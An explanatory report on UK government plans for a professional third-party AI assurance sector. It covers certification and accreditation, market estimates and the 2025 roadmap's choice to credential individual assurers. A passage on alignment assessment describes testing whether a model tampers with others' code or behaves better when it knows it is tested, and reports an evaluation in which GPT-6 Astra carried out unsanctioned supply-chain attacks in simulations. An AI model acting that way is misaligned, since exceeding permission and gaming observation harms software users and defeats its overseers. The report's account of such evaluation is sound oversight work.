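# UK government plans for a professional third-party AI assurance sector

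## What AI assurance is and how Britain certifies and accredits

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy and works as intended. An employer that buys software to sort job applications wants to know whether it picks suitable people and whether it discriminates against women. Applicants want to know this too, but they cannot check for themselves. Since 2021 the British government has tried to build a market of independent firms that can make such checks. Its main document, the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), proposes a new profession of AI assurers.

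Britain already has an elaborate system for deciding whose judgement to trust on boilers, blood tests and financial accounts, and the plans for AI use its terms. These terms have exact meanings, but people use them loosely in everyday speech, especially "certification" and "accreditation".

The term "assurance" comes from accountancy. *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide for businesses from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), divides the work into three steps. Measuring means gathering evidence. For example, a tester runs a few thousand applications through the sorting software, counts who gets through, and reads the documents on how the vendor built it. Evaluating means comparing that evidence with a benchmark, such as a technical standard or a regulator's guideline. Communicating means giving the results to the people who have to decide, in a report,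 a dashboard or, in the longer run, a certificate.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body, explained the purpose of assurance in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) by distinguishing trust, which is whether people rely on a system, from trustworthiness, which is whether the system deserves it. People may rely on a bad system or refuse a good one. CDEI took its model of a proper assurance job from accounting. The model has five elements: three parties (the one responsible for the thing under examination, the practitioner who examines it, and the user who relies on the result), an agreed subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a conclusion. In AI the weak element is the criteria. CDEI observed in 2021 that AI auditing without commonly accepted standards was closer to advisory work, because so much depended on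 the auditor's own judgement, and DSIT wrote in its 2024 guide that "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

### The main techniques

Assurers have a range of methods, and most jobs combine several.

- Impact assessment: a structured attempt to anticipate a system's wider effects, for instance on equality, human rights, data protection or the environment.
- Bias audit: an examination of a system's inputs and outputs for unfair treatment of particular groups.
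- Performance testing: measurement of the system against quantitative requirements that somebody fixed in advance.
- Red teaming: a deliberate attack, in which testers try to make the system do what it should not.
- Conformity assessment: a demonstration that a product, service or system meets specified requirements, usually before it goes on the market. Testing, inspection and certification all fall under this heading.
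- Formal verification: a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a stated requirement.

CDEI arranged such methods along a spectrum from impact assessment to formal verification. Impact assessment suits cases where harms are uncertain and the assessor has to use judgement. Formal verification works only where the assessor can state the requirement precisely, which is why nobody can formally guarantee that a system's outputs are fair. Performance testing can establish that software meets its requirements, but the requirements may be wrong for the job. According to CDEI, most accidents involving software trace back to flawed requirements rather than errors in coding or testing. The application sorter might match past hiring decisions very accurately and still produce bad results if those decisions were bad.

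### Who does the checking

In first-party assurance, the maker checks its own product. In second-party assurance, the buyer or user checks it. The Standards Portal, a reference site on conformity assessment, defines second-party testing as testing by someone with a user's interest in the product. In third-party assurance, an organisation independent of both checks it. For example, the vendor of the sorting software might test it before release, the employer might run its own trial before paying, and an outside laboratory with no stake in the sale might test it for either of them.

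CDEI argued for third-party assurance on the grounds that the business interests of companies in the AI supply chain would often make first-party and second-party checks too weak to justify trust. Official policy on assurance in general is more neutral. In *Conformity assessment and accreditation policy in the UK* (2023), the Department for Business and Trade deals mainly with third-party assessment but says it has no preference for it, and adds that badly applied conformity assessment can burden business and inhibit innovation.

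Even an independent check can be too narrow, because the company paying for it usually decides what it covers. CDEI warned of "ethics washing", in which companies commission assurance selectively to improve their reputations. A vendor of software that screens applicants could commission an honest, competent bias audit without ever having anyone test whether the software can tell good applicants from bad ones.

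### What a certificate covers

Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a person, process, product or management system meets a stated standard. Much of the confusion about AI assurance comes from mixing up these four categories. The application sorter can illustrate all of them.

Suppose an auditor tests the sorter for bias. To certify the auditor as a person, a certifier would check that she has the right knowledge. For process certification, it would check that her method follows the relevant standard for measuring bias. For product certification, it would examine the sorter itself. For management-system certification, it would check whether the company that sells the sorter has policies for managing AI, people responsible for carrying them out, and records that they do so. The main standard for AI management systems is ISO/IEC 42001.

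Only the product certificate is about the sorter. From the other three, a buyer can only infer that the sorter is more likely to be good because the auditor is competent, the method is sound or the company is well run. That inference may be reasonable, but a certified company can sell a biased product, and a certified auditor may never have seen the sorter. UKAS, the national accreditation body, similarly warns buyers that a testing firm may hold a certificate for ISO 9001, the widely used quality management standard, without having demonstrated the technical competence to produce valid and accurate results (UKAS, 2022).

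People can also gain recognition through registration. In its roadmap, the UK government distinguishes this from professional certification, which gives people the chance to develop expertise in a subject. For registration, an authority assesses a person's existing skills, knowledge and experience against a professional standard. Registered people are also accountable for their conduct. Teachers, dentists and lawyers work under such arrangements.

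### Accreditation

Almost any firm can issue certificates, so buyers need a way to tell good certifiers from bad ones. Accreditation meets that need by formally confirming that a body which certifies, tests or inspects is competent and impartial. In the United Kingdom it comes from the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which DBT's *Accreditation* describes as the sole national accreditation body, a not-for-profit organisation that government appointed under 2009 regulations and that is funded mostly by fees from the bodies it assesses. UKAS's *Accreditation vs Certification* and other trade sources say that accreditation bodies "check the checkers". A company that passes an audit holds certification, and the body that audited it holds accreditation. CDEI's 2021 roadmap used the word more loosely, counting chartered status for individuals as a form of accreditation.

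UKAS accredits each body only for specific activities, which are listed in a published schedule. The schedule is a better guide to what the accreditation covers than the logo. UKAS gives the example of a medical laboratory accredited to test saliva swabs for COVID-19 antigens, whose accreditation does not cover other kinds of sample or other antigens in saliva. By the same logic, a body accredited to certify companies' AI management systems would need a separate assessment before it could claim accreditation for testing models.

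Accreditation also comes with conditions on impartiality. An accredited certifier may not sell consultancy alongside certification, according to UKAS's *Accreditation*, because it would then be assessing its own advice. DSIT adds in its guide that UKAS cannot accredit organisations that offer "assurance as a service" to clients whose own services UKAS may also review. These conditions are awkward for AI, where firms often sell advice and checking together.

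Certifiers can operate without accreditation, and many do. An unaccredited certifier may be good but will struggle to prove it. DBT warns that an organisation that falsely suggests it has official accreditation may be committing an offence. The government monitors UKAS, and accreditation bodies from other countries review it regularly.

### Who vouches for a gas engineer

The whole arrangement is easier to see in the gas trade, where it has been running for decades. The Gas Safe Register operates under an agreement with the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the safety regulator. No business may legally do gas work within the scope of the regulations unless it is on the register, and the register employs inspectors who check engineers' completed work. Householders can ask a gas engineer for an identity card. According to HSE's *Gas Safe Register*, the front has a photograph, a registration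 number and an expiry date, and the back lists the kinds of work the engineer may do, such as cookers, boilers or fires.

The register relies on evidence of competence rather than examining engineers itself. Engineers must produce this evidence for each type of work before they can join, and IGEM's *Assessment* sets out that they must renew it every five years. A common form of evidence is a certificate from a national scheme. A certification body tests the engineer in theory and practice and passes on the outcome. BPEC, one such body, undertakes in its *ACS* to upload the results to the register.

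The scheme's rulebook, Energy & Utility Skills' *Operational requirements for certification bodies operating the nationally accredited certification scheme* (2024), allows only UKAS-accredited bodies to issue these certificates. To keep teaching separate from examining, it normally requires trainers to wait two years before they assess anyone in the subject they taught. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for a Derbyshire firm, Cert-ain Certification, lists the certification of gas fitters under ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people. A separate industry body sets the criteria the fitters must meet and typically updates them once a year.

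UKAS vouches for the certifier, the certifier vouches for the engineer's competence, and the householder can see this on the register. Neither UKAS nor the certifier has looked at the householder's boiler. The householder infers that it will be safe because a competent person has worked on it. That inference is fair for gas because the criteria are settled, the law requires registration, and inspectors check afterwards. A profession of AI assurers would ask the public to make the same inference about AI systems on much weaker grounds. No British law requires an AI assurer to register, and the UK government acknowledges in its roadmap that technical standards for AI systems and for assuring them are still in development.

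### The bodies in the British plans

The system behind the gas engineer is part of what officials call the national quality infrastructure, which covers standards, measurement, accreditation and conformity assessment, and the enforcement that backs them. Besides UKAS, two of its institutions recur in the plans for AI, and the UK government's *The UK's National Quality Infrastructure* sets out their roles. The British Standards Institution (BSI), the national standards body, produces British standards and represents the country in writing international ones. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) maintains the primary standards of measurement, so that a kilogram or a volt is the same in every British laboratory.

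Three more organisations are outside that system. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, is the professional body for computing and leads the consortium that is working towards an AI assurance profession. DSIT, which wrote the 2025 roadmap and convened the consortium, closed in July 2026, when the government divided its functions among other departments. The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the government body that tests the most advanced AI models. It moved to the Cabinet Office in the same reorganisation, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

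### Two questions about one model

The AI Security Institute (AISI) studies frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model from 2024 is ordinary by the end of 2026. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the areas in which it has tested such models, including cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, and the safeguards meant to stop misuse.

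Many of those tests measure what a model can do, whereas an alignment assessment examines what it will do when it has a choice, and whether its own goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend, including when it believes that nobody is observing it. A governance audit checks an organisation's policies, records and responsibilities. DSIT listed examples of what such an audit would look for: clear lines of responsibility, ways for staff to raise concerns, procedures for identifying and reducing risks, and external reporting.

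An alignment assessor examining a model built to work on software without supervision might place it in a simulated computer network and give it a task that it could finish sooner by tampering with somebody else's code. The assessor would check whether the model tampers without permission and whether it behaves better when it can tell that it is being tested. A governance auditor examining the same model need not run it at all. If the company's testers saw the model tampering, the auditor would check who had the authority to delay its release, whether the finding reached that person, and what the records show about the decision.

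Assessors are already pursuing the first line of questioning. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute published an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. Counting bad actions is only part of an alignment assessment, because the assessor still has to work out whether the model was pursuing its own aim, misreading its instructions or just being too eager to finish. But the count is evidence about the model that inspecting OpenAI's policies could not have produced.

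An audit of a company and a test of its model can also give different results. A company may keep immaculate records and still have a model that attacks other people's software, or keep hardly any and have a model that behaves well. The audit is still useful because a worrying test result is of little use if nobody has a duty to act on it.

Governance audit and technical assessment also call for different people. DSIT's research with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, found that governance audit relies more on skills such as leadership and strategy, and technical assessment more on deep knowledge of complex AI systems. But the UK government treats both as branches of AI auditing, which it suggests as a starting point for the new profession, so its promise of more and better auditors leaves open what they will examine.

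## 2021 to January 2025: the first roadmap and the size of the market

In 2021 the European Commission published a draft law on AI. The British government instead relied on its existing regulators and on a market for AI assurance. In its National AI Strategy that year, it said it aimed to build "the most trusted and pro-innovation system for AI governance in the world", and as a first step it promised a plan for the assurance industry. CDEI published that plan, the 2021 roadmap, in December. Chris Philp, then the technology minister, wrote in the foreword that people who build and use AI needed the means to check it "as a market-based complement to more formal regulation".

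In practice, assurance had to do more than complement regulation because Britain had no general AI law. The government also had an economic argument against creating a new AI regulator. It commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to compare a central AI regulator with changes to the rules that existing regulators enforce. The resulting paper, *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, found that a central regulator could reduce the country's AI revenue between 2023 and 2032 by £3 billion more than the rule changes would. The figure covers only revenue, not any harm that a regulator might prevent.

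Relying on a voluntary market created a difficulty, because assurance providers would have customers only if someone wanted the checks enough to pay for them. A law requiring companies to have their systems checked would create that demand.

### What CDEI asked for

CDEI wanted companies that build and use AI to understand the risks well enough to ask for evidence about them. It asked standards bodies for common ways of measuring AI risk and performance, and for management-system standards that organisations could seek certification against. It asked professional and accreditation bodies to work together on ways to make AI assurance a profession, though it thought it too early to choose between chartered status for individuals and accreditation for firms. It wanted regulators to turn their concerns into guidelines precise enough for an assessor to check against. It also wanted companies to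 open their systems to independent researchers, much as software firms pay outsiders who report security flaws.

The government's role was to help shape the market, alongside regulators and industry, where skills were short or incentives were weak. CDEI's summary of the steps needed does not include a legal duty to buy assurance.

CDEI hoped for a thriving assurance industry within five years, by December 2026. It thought the industry could be worth billions if it grew as British cyber security had. The cyber security industry employed 43,000 full-time workers in 2019 and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy.

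Three years into the five-year roadmap, progress on its harder requests was slow. In November 2024, DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* reported that the UK had no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance and that technical standards were still in development. Buyers also had no good way to tell whether an assurance product worked.

### What the government produced

Most of the government's output in these years was guidance. In 2023 it launched a portfolio of AI assurance techniques, which it keeps adding to and which is meant to show companies how they could use them. It published *Introduction to AI assurance* in February 2024 and guidance for employers that buy AI for recruitment in March. The government also funded the AI Standards Hub, which offers online training and helps British organisations take part in writing standards. All of this could help companies that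 already wanted assurance to understand the field.

In the November 2024 report, DSIT added four actions. It would gather guidance and tools on one online platform. It would write a roadmap for third-party assurance by the end of the year, though this did not appear until September 2025. It would research new assurance techniques with AISI and put more money into AISI's grants for systemic safety. It would also develop a tool to translate between the terms different countries use, starting with the United States.

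The most concrete product was AI Management Essentials (AIME), a free self-assessment tool on which DSIT opened a consultation the same day. DSIT based it on ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act and the US standards institute NIST's risk framework, and aimed it at organisations, including small firms, that would find those documents difficult to use. In the medium term, DSIT wanted to build AIME into government procurement to push suppliers towards good practice.

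AIME is first-party assurance, because companies assess themselves. It covers governance, or how a company manages AI, and does not test what the company has built. A company could complete it honestly without anybody running its model. AIME is still a reasonable baseline for small firms.

The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 included assurance in a programme to spread AI use across the economy. According to DSIT's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), a ministerial statement to Parliament, the plan included commitments to support the assurance ecosystem, and the 2025 roadmap builds on them. CDEI had also argued that trust would help adoption, but by 2025 adoption and growth had become the main case for assurance, so the size of the market mattered much more.

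### Counting the assurers

Nearly everyone quotes the figures from the November 2024 report, in which DSIT estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employed 12,572 people and generated £1.01 billion in gross value added (GVA). GVA is the value of what a firm produces minus the cost of the goods and services it buys in to produce it, so it is smaller than revenue. *Where are we now with AI assurance* (2025), published by the accountants' institute ICAEW, wrongly reports the £1 billion as revenue.

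Frontier Economics did the economic analysis. In November 2023 the government awarded the firm a £159,725 contract for work under its AI Assurance Programme, due to finish by March 2024, according to Contracts Finder (2023), the official register of public contracts. The notice does not include the study's title, but the dates and subject fit the market study. If this was the market study, its "2024" figures describe the market around the start of 2024.

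The 524 firms fall into four groups:

- 84 specialised companies, for which assurance is part of the core business
- 225 AI developers
- 182 diversified firms, which sell assurance among other things
- 33 in-house adopters

Charities, universities and research institutes are outside the count because they do not sell commercial services.

Only 16% of the firms are specialists, and most of these are small or very small. They account for £0.36 billion, a little over a third of the value. DSIT noted that AI developers are the largest group of suppliers, probably because they can see inside the models, and are also important customers for assurance. A developer can independently assess somebody else's system, but the count does not separate that work from developers' other assurance work. The total therefore does not measure the third-party market, and the UK government concedes in the 2025 roadmap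 that third-party firms are a relatively small part of the total.

DSIT's main report gives the categories but leaves the search method to Frontier's separate assessment. An earlier Frontier study, described in the Open Data Institute's *Data assurance market*, shows how such counts can work. Researchers used software to search more than two million British business websites, along with news, social media and company records, for keywords such as "data certification" and "IT governance". They found 890 firms with 30,000 staff, which the UK government cited in 2021 as a sign of how AI assurance might grow. This method finds firms by the words they use to describe themselves. Its users still have to decide how much of a mixed company's income to count as assurance. Because 440 of the 524 AI assurance firms are outside the specialist group, such a decision could change the total considerably.

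Comparisons over time are similarly weak. The government's 2023 study of the AI sector found only 17 specialised assurance companies, and DSIT took the rise to 84 as a sign of significant growth. Some of the rise surely was growth, but the 2023 study covered the whole AI sector, and a study devoted to assurance would probably find more assurance firms even if the market had not grown.

In the 2025 roadmap, the UK government wrote that its November 2024 analysis had identified "an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms", but the minister's foreword gives a figure of over 524 companies "operating in the market". The number 161 does not appear in the main text of the 2024 report, and no combination of the report's four groups adds up to it. The wording suggests that 161 firms are based in the UK, while the 524 include foreign companies that sell there. The government does not explain the difference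 in the roadmap. The figures for market value and jobs refer to the 524 companies.

### Two forecasts for 2035

In November 2024, Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* forecast that the market would reach £6.53 billion of gross value added (GVA) by 2035 if it kept growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of the existing barriers persisted. Journalists and officials rounded this to "six-fold" growth. The barriers it identified were unequal information between buyers and sellers, benefits that go to people who have not paid for them, uncertainty about AI itself, and a failure to coordinate.

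Frontier's forecast assumed that past growth would continue, but most of the public accounts changed or dropped that condition. DSIT gave Frontier's version in the body of its report, but the executive summary made the same £6.53 billion depend on realising opportunities for growth, and the minister's foreword made it depend on action. The Scottish AI Alliance's *DSIT launches ‘Assuring the Future of AI’ report and public consultation* says the market will grow six-fold "if market barriers are addressed". Pinsent Masons' *UK government outlines actions to facilitate AI assurance market growth*, from a law firm's news service, opens with the six-fold projection and attaches no condition. The versions with new conditions presented the growth as a result of policy. If Frontier was right, the market could reach £6.53 billion even if none of the government's measures worked, so reaching that figure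 would not be evidence that they had.

The larger forecast, £18.8 billion, appeared on 3 September 2025 with the new roadmap. It depends on the country overcoming the barriers to widespread AI adoption, which is a much bigger task than fixing the market for assurance. The roadmap's foreword gives the figure as a minimum, "over £18.8 billion", but DSIT told Parliament the same day that the market could be worth "as much as £18.8 billion", which makes it a maximum. Neither document gives a source or method for the figure, and the only 2035 forecast in Frontier's own summary of its study is £6.53 billion. Later writers who use £18.8 billion, including researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, cite the roadmap.

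Over the eleven years from 2024 to 2035, each forecast's yearly growth factor is the eleventh root of its final value divided by the starting value. For the lower forecast, (6.53 ÷ 1.01)^(1/11) is about 1.185, or growth of 18% to 19% a year. For the higher one, (18.8 ÷ 1.01)^(1/11) is about 1.305, or 30% a year. By 2035, this difference in growth makes the higher forecast nearly three times the lower one.

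CDEI took cyber security as its model, so the table compares that sector with the whole AI sector. The cyber security figures are the main results of the government's 2026 analysis, as reported in Digital Watch's *Cybersecurity sector revenue reaches £14.7 billion in UK*. The AI figures come from the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*.

| Sector | GVA | Firms | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
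| AI assurance, 2024 | £1.01bn | 524 | 12,572 |
| Whole AI sector, 2024 | £11.8bn | 5,862 | 86,139 |
| Cyber security, 2026 analysis | £9.1bn | 2,603 | about 69,600 |
| AI assurance, 2035, lower forecast | £6.53bn | | |
| AI assurance, 2035, higher forecast | £18.8bn | | |

Cyber security grew from nearly £4 billion in 2019 to £9.1 billion, or between 12% and 15% a year. Its GVA rose by 17% in the latest year. To meet the lower forecast, AI assurance would have to sustain slightly faster growth than that for eleven years, which is optimistic but possible for a young market. Under the higher forecast, AI assurance would become twice as big as cyber security is now. It would need about 144,000 people even if each worker produced as much as a cyber security worker does today, and AI assurance employers already complain that they cannot find staff.

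The best argument for the higher number is that assurance depends on AI, and AI is growing very fast. The GVA of the British AI sector doubled between 2023 and 2024. If the sector grew by an average of 30% a year until 2035 and assurance kept pace, the assurance market would reach £18.8 billion. Both conditions are assumptions, and nobody has shown that buyers will want enough checking to meet the second.

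A repeated count, like the one for cyber security, would help to settle the matter. DSIT's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) uses the same main steps as earlier editions so that readers can compare years. For AI assurance, the government was still using the 2024 figure of £1.01 billion in its September 2025 roadmap. The market should be worth about £1.4 billion in 2026 under the lower forecast and about £1.7 billion under the higher one. The closest recent measurement is of a neighbouring trade, the firms that sell security services for AI. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* reports 66 of them in a 2025 study and 111 in 2026. That is rapid growth from a small base, but the number of firms doesn't show how much revenue they earn.

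### Who buys assurance

For its 2024 report, DSIT drew on a survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, interviews with 30 more and focus groups with 35 members of the public. The published results mostly cover what people knew. Nearly all the business leaders had heard of risk assessments (98%) and performance testing (94%). Fewer had heard of bias audits (62%) or red teaming (35%), which is one of the techniques an alignment assessor would need. Only 44% felt comfortable showing that their AI complied with existing British rules. That could be a reason to hire an assurer, but many of these companies did not understand what assurance was.

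DSIT also reported that most customers bought assurance to protect their reputations, and that specialised firms' main customers were in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where checking is already routine. It cited a study by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of British regulators, which found that larger providers tended to sell audits of a system's whole life cycle and smaller ones "more hands-off governance audits". Since most specialists are small, much of the independent trade probably consists of checking policies and records.

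DSIT also estimated unmet demand at between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion. This is the difference between the market's current turnover and what customers might spend, and does not represent actual orders.

Officials had direct control over government purchasing, but the 2025 roadmap does not mention AIME or require departments to buy assurance or demand it of suppliers. Frontier had listed incentives for uptake among five areas where policy could speed up growth. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of AI, has similarly argued that certification would need support such as public funding or subsidies, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*. The government has been more willing to pay for the development of assurance tools than to pay or require anyone to use them.

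Defence and security offer the best test of demand, because mistakes there can kill people and the budgets are large. For *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 officials and suppliers between August and October 2025. The sample is small but covers actual buyers, and demand was uneven. Intelligence agencies adopted AI early, when there were few outside assurers to hire, so they built their own teams and now buy only specialised tools from outside. Police forces buy independent tests. For live facial recognition, they used NPL, the measurement laboratory, which subcontracted a private company. Several interviewees described outside assurers as critical to the armed forces, which lack the staff to do everything themselves.

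Interviewees also wanted independence, and some thought that vendors making claims about the safety of their own products were assessing themselves. Without certification, willing buyers struggled to tell good assurers from bad ones and often adapted their own processes instead. Secrecy limited them to companies with security clearance. Procurement was slow, and one official said that buying models the way the ministry buys tanks would yield one a decade. Karner and colleagues also heard that assurance firms concentrated on frontier AI, while defence and security bodies needed checks on a much wider range of systems. Growth in the market may therefore not bring more testing of frontier models, and firms equipped for such testing may not find customers in the UK.

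The case that insurers want AI assurance rests more on argument than evidence. In theory they should want it, since an insurer covering losses from an AI system would like to know how likely the system is to fail. *Assuring growth* (2024), a report by the think tank Social Market Foundation, includes insurance costs among the losses that companies could reduce by managing AI risks well. But Karner and colleagues list insurers, alongside venture capitalists and the officials responsible for AI projects, among those who still need the value of assurance explained to them, which suggests that insurers did not yet generally require it.

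Industry bodies are more confident. techUK, the technology trade association, leads the industry advisory group of the consortium that is working towards an assurance profession. When it announced that role in June 2026, in *DSIT’s AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*, it described a real opportunity for the UK and cited the market's size relative to the economy. That comparison came from DSIT, which found in 2024 that the British market was larger relative to the economy than those of the United States, Germany and France. The finding covers supply in a single year, and techUK's members include companies that sell assurance.

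Foreign law may have done more for demand than British policy has. The DRCF study found that British customers seeking assurance increasingly looked to the EU's AI Act and New York's law on bias audits. A British company that sells recruitment software in Germany has to meet the European rules regardless of British law. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force in July 2026 and postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Some companies will still prepare early, but a small assurance firm that hired staff for the original deadline now has to wait at least sixteen months longer for the business that deadline would have brought.

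## September 2025: three routes to quality and the choice of a profession

In its roadmap of 3 September 2025, DSIT returned to a problem it had described the previous November: companies hiring an AI assurer cannot easily tell a good one from a bad one. Officials considered certifying assurers' methods, accrediting assurance firms, and certifying or registering the individuals who do the work, and they chose the third option.

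All three routes are ways to vet those who provide AI assurance. The UK government excluded certification of AI products from the roadmap's scope, but said its approach would complement a product certification regime if one emerged.

### The four barriers

DSIT drew on Frontier Economics' market study, roundtables with industry, regulators, standards and accreditation bodies and assurance providers, and research it had commissioned on how British assurance might interact with the EU's AI Act. It concluded that problems with quality, skills, access to information and innovation were holding back independent assurers.

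The UK government wrote that nobody could be sure how good the AI assurance services on sale were. People could already buy certificates in AI assurance skills, but officials found these hard to judge. UKAS checks the bodies that examine gas engineers, but it had not accredited any of the organisations that issued AI assurance certificates.

The evidence on skills came mostly from employers. Assurance firms, especially small ones, told officials they struggled to attract and keep staff who combined knowledge of machine learning, law, governance and standards. DSIT did not estimate how many posts were vacant. It considered the lack of diversity in the AI workforce a practical problem, because assurers are supposed to challenge the assumptions developers build into their systems.

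Access to information is a problem because an assurer may need to see training data, the model itself or records of how the company manages it, and the company can refuse. It may worry about trade secrets, care more about releasing the product, or not realise that its system is risky. It may also hand over too much if nobody has told it what the assurer needs, which creates a security risk.

Innovation is the barrier most relevant to frontier models. The government wrote that AI able to match people at most cognitive tasks looked increasingly likely in the near future, and that assurers would need new tests for it. Such tests are hard to design because outside firms see little of how developers build their models, and investors have little reason to fund the work. DSIT had run one small programme of this kind, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which gave four teams over £500,000 between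 them to develop bias audits for healthcare, recruitment, finance and higher education. AISI had expertise on advanced models, but DSIT noted that it focused on security risks and evaluations by developers, and did not cover assurance across the whole supply chain.

### What the 38% figure measured

The roadmap's only statistic on the quality of assurance tools is that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. It comes from *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. DSIT used it to support the claim that some tools "on the market" do not work, but the figure does not measure this.

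Kaye and Dixon examined 18 tools published by governments and international bodies, most of them guidance documents, questionnaires and frameworks. They counted a tool as problematic if it mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three methods. Two of these, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. The third is the four-fifths rule from American employment practice, under which a selection process is suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. If the application sorter passed 50% of men and 35% of women, the women's rate would be 70% of the men's and the sorter would fail. Kaye and Dixon cited research on the weaknesses of SHAP and LIME, and objected to developers taking the four-fifths rule out of its original setting and building it into general software for measuring bias.

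Seven of the 18 tools (38.9%) met the test, so one more or fewer would have moved the result by over five percentage points. A passing mention counted as much as a working component. Singapore's AI Verify software runs SHAP, while the US Government Accountability Office only named a toolkit, AI Fairness 360, as an example of guidance that agencies might consider. One of that toolkit's algorithms draws on research that uses the 80% threshold. The OECD's entire catalogue of tools counted as one tool. None of the seven is British, and none is a service that an assurance firm sells.

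A British buyer therefore cannot tell from the figure how many assurance products are bad. The figure is better evidence that experts have not agreed on methods, since governments with plenty of advisers were recommending measures that researchers dispute. This disagreement bears directly on whether Britain is ready to certify anyone.

### Four actions, three of them for a consortium

The UK government proposed roughly one action for each barrier. For quality, DSIT would convene a consortium of professional bodies, quality infrastructure organisations and others, under a lead partner, to work towards an AI assurance profession. In its first year the consortium would write a voluntary code of ethics. It would also help develop a framework of the skills assurers need, and map the information they need for each type of job. For innovation, DSIT would set up an £11 million fund for new assurance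 methods, with applications to open in spring 2026.

The consortium therefore got most of the work. DSIT committed to convening and supporting it and to paying for the fund. Once the skills framework was ready, officials would look at the available courses and decide whether to invest in more. They would also "explore levers" to get companies to follow any guidelines on sharing information. None of the actions obliges a company to hire an assurer or give one access.

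### Certifying the method

Under process certification, a firm whose audits include performance tests could get a certificate for that part of its work.

The UK government gave the example of BSI's Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing service, in which BSI examines a client's algorithms, models and data to verify that the system performs as intended. BSI uses an international document, ISO/IEC 24027, to standardise how it measures bias. DSIT suggested that somebody could develop a certification against this document in future. The 2021 edition is an ISO technical report, which offers information but sets no requirements, so a certifier would first need criteria that a firm could pass or fail.

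The attraction of this route is consistency. If two assurers follow the same certified procedure, a buyer knows what to expect from each and can compare their results. The procedures would rest on international standards, so British firms could also sell their services abroad more easily.

DSIT's first objection was cost. It cited a 2021 survey which found that certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating IT security, took six months to a year on average and that the price kept many firms out. The comparison is loose, because companies use the Common Criteria mainly to evaluate products such as smart cards and firewalls. An assurer could get a method certified once and spread the cost over many clients, but a small firm would still have to pay for certification before it had those clients.

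The other objections are stronger. Assurers often combine several procedures to suit a client, so a certificate for one procedure may cover little of the job. Best practice is still emerging, and DSIT worried that certifying a method now would imply a consensus that does not exist. A firm with a certified method would also have a reason not to improve it, because changes could require recertification.

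Esther Mallowah, head of technology policy at the accountants' institute ICAEW, said in its *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) that assurers can apply ISAE 3000 to AI. Accountants already use this international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial accounts, including how to plan the work, gather evidence and report. Mallowah left open whether it is sufficient. An assurer could follow it and still have no agreed way to measure whether the application sorter is fair.

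### Accrediting the firm

Under accreditation, UKAS would examine the assurance firm itself. The UK government expected this to give firms a credible mark of quality and help them sell abroad. CertCheck, a UKAS service, could also help customers find them.

DSIT thought it would be hard to write requirements that fit all AI assurance firms because their work varies so much. UKAS also had few standards to assess them against. DSIT cited a UKAS pilot for bodies that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001, but officials admitted that such efforts were limited in scope.

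DSIT thought the most feasible version in the near term was "accredited management system certification". A UKAS-accredited certifier, rather than UKAS itself, would check that the assurance firm manages its work in a way that should produce a consistent service. That is useful to know about a supplier, but a well-run firm may still use the wrong test.

DSIT called both process certification and accreditation promising for the future and decided that the market was not mature enough for either.

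### Registering the person

The remaining route was to certify the people who do the assurance. The UK government argued that a recognised credential would let firms show customers that their staff were competent, and would give newcomers confidence that a course led to a career. It also saw two drawbacks. A credential depends on training courses and qualifications, and somebody has to decide where AI assurance ends and neighbouring fields such as data science, cyber security and privacy begin.

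As evidence of demand, DSIT cited BCS's call to register AI assurance professionals and the Alliance for Data Science Professionals' certifications. On launch day, BCS wrote that its recommendations "feature throughout the Roadmap", and it went on to lead the consortium. This is not improper, and professional bodies know more than most about running a profession. But they also award credentials, so their enthusiasm is weaker evidence of demand than a request from customers would have been. Some customer evidence came later, from the defence and security buyers whom Karner and colleagues interviewed.

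DSIT asked a consortium to do preparatory work, after which the consortium "can work towards" a certification or registration scheme for AI assurers. DSIT set no date for the scheme, did not say who would run it and did not choose between the two forms. The choice matters to the public because a register would also hold assurers accountable for their conduct. DSIT suggested starting with AI auditors, because auditing is more mature than other kinds of assurance and has a particular role in independent checks. It did not create a professional body, and wrote that setting up a regulated industry body and a professional standard immediately "may be premature".

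### The cyber security model

DSIT gave the UK Cyber Security Council as its example of a young profession. The government identified the need for the profession in its 2016 cyber security strategy, and the Council received its royal charter in 2022.

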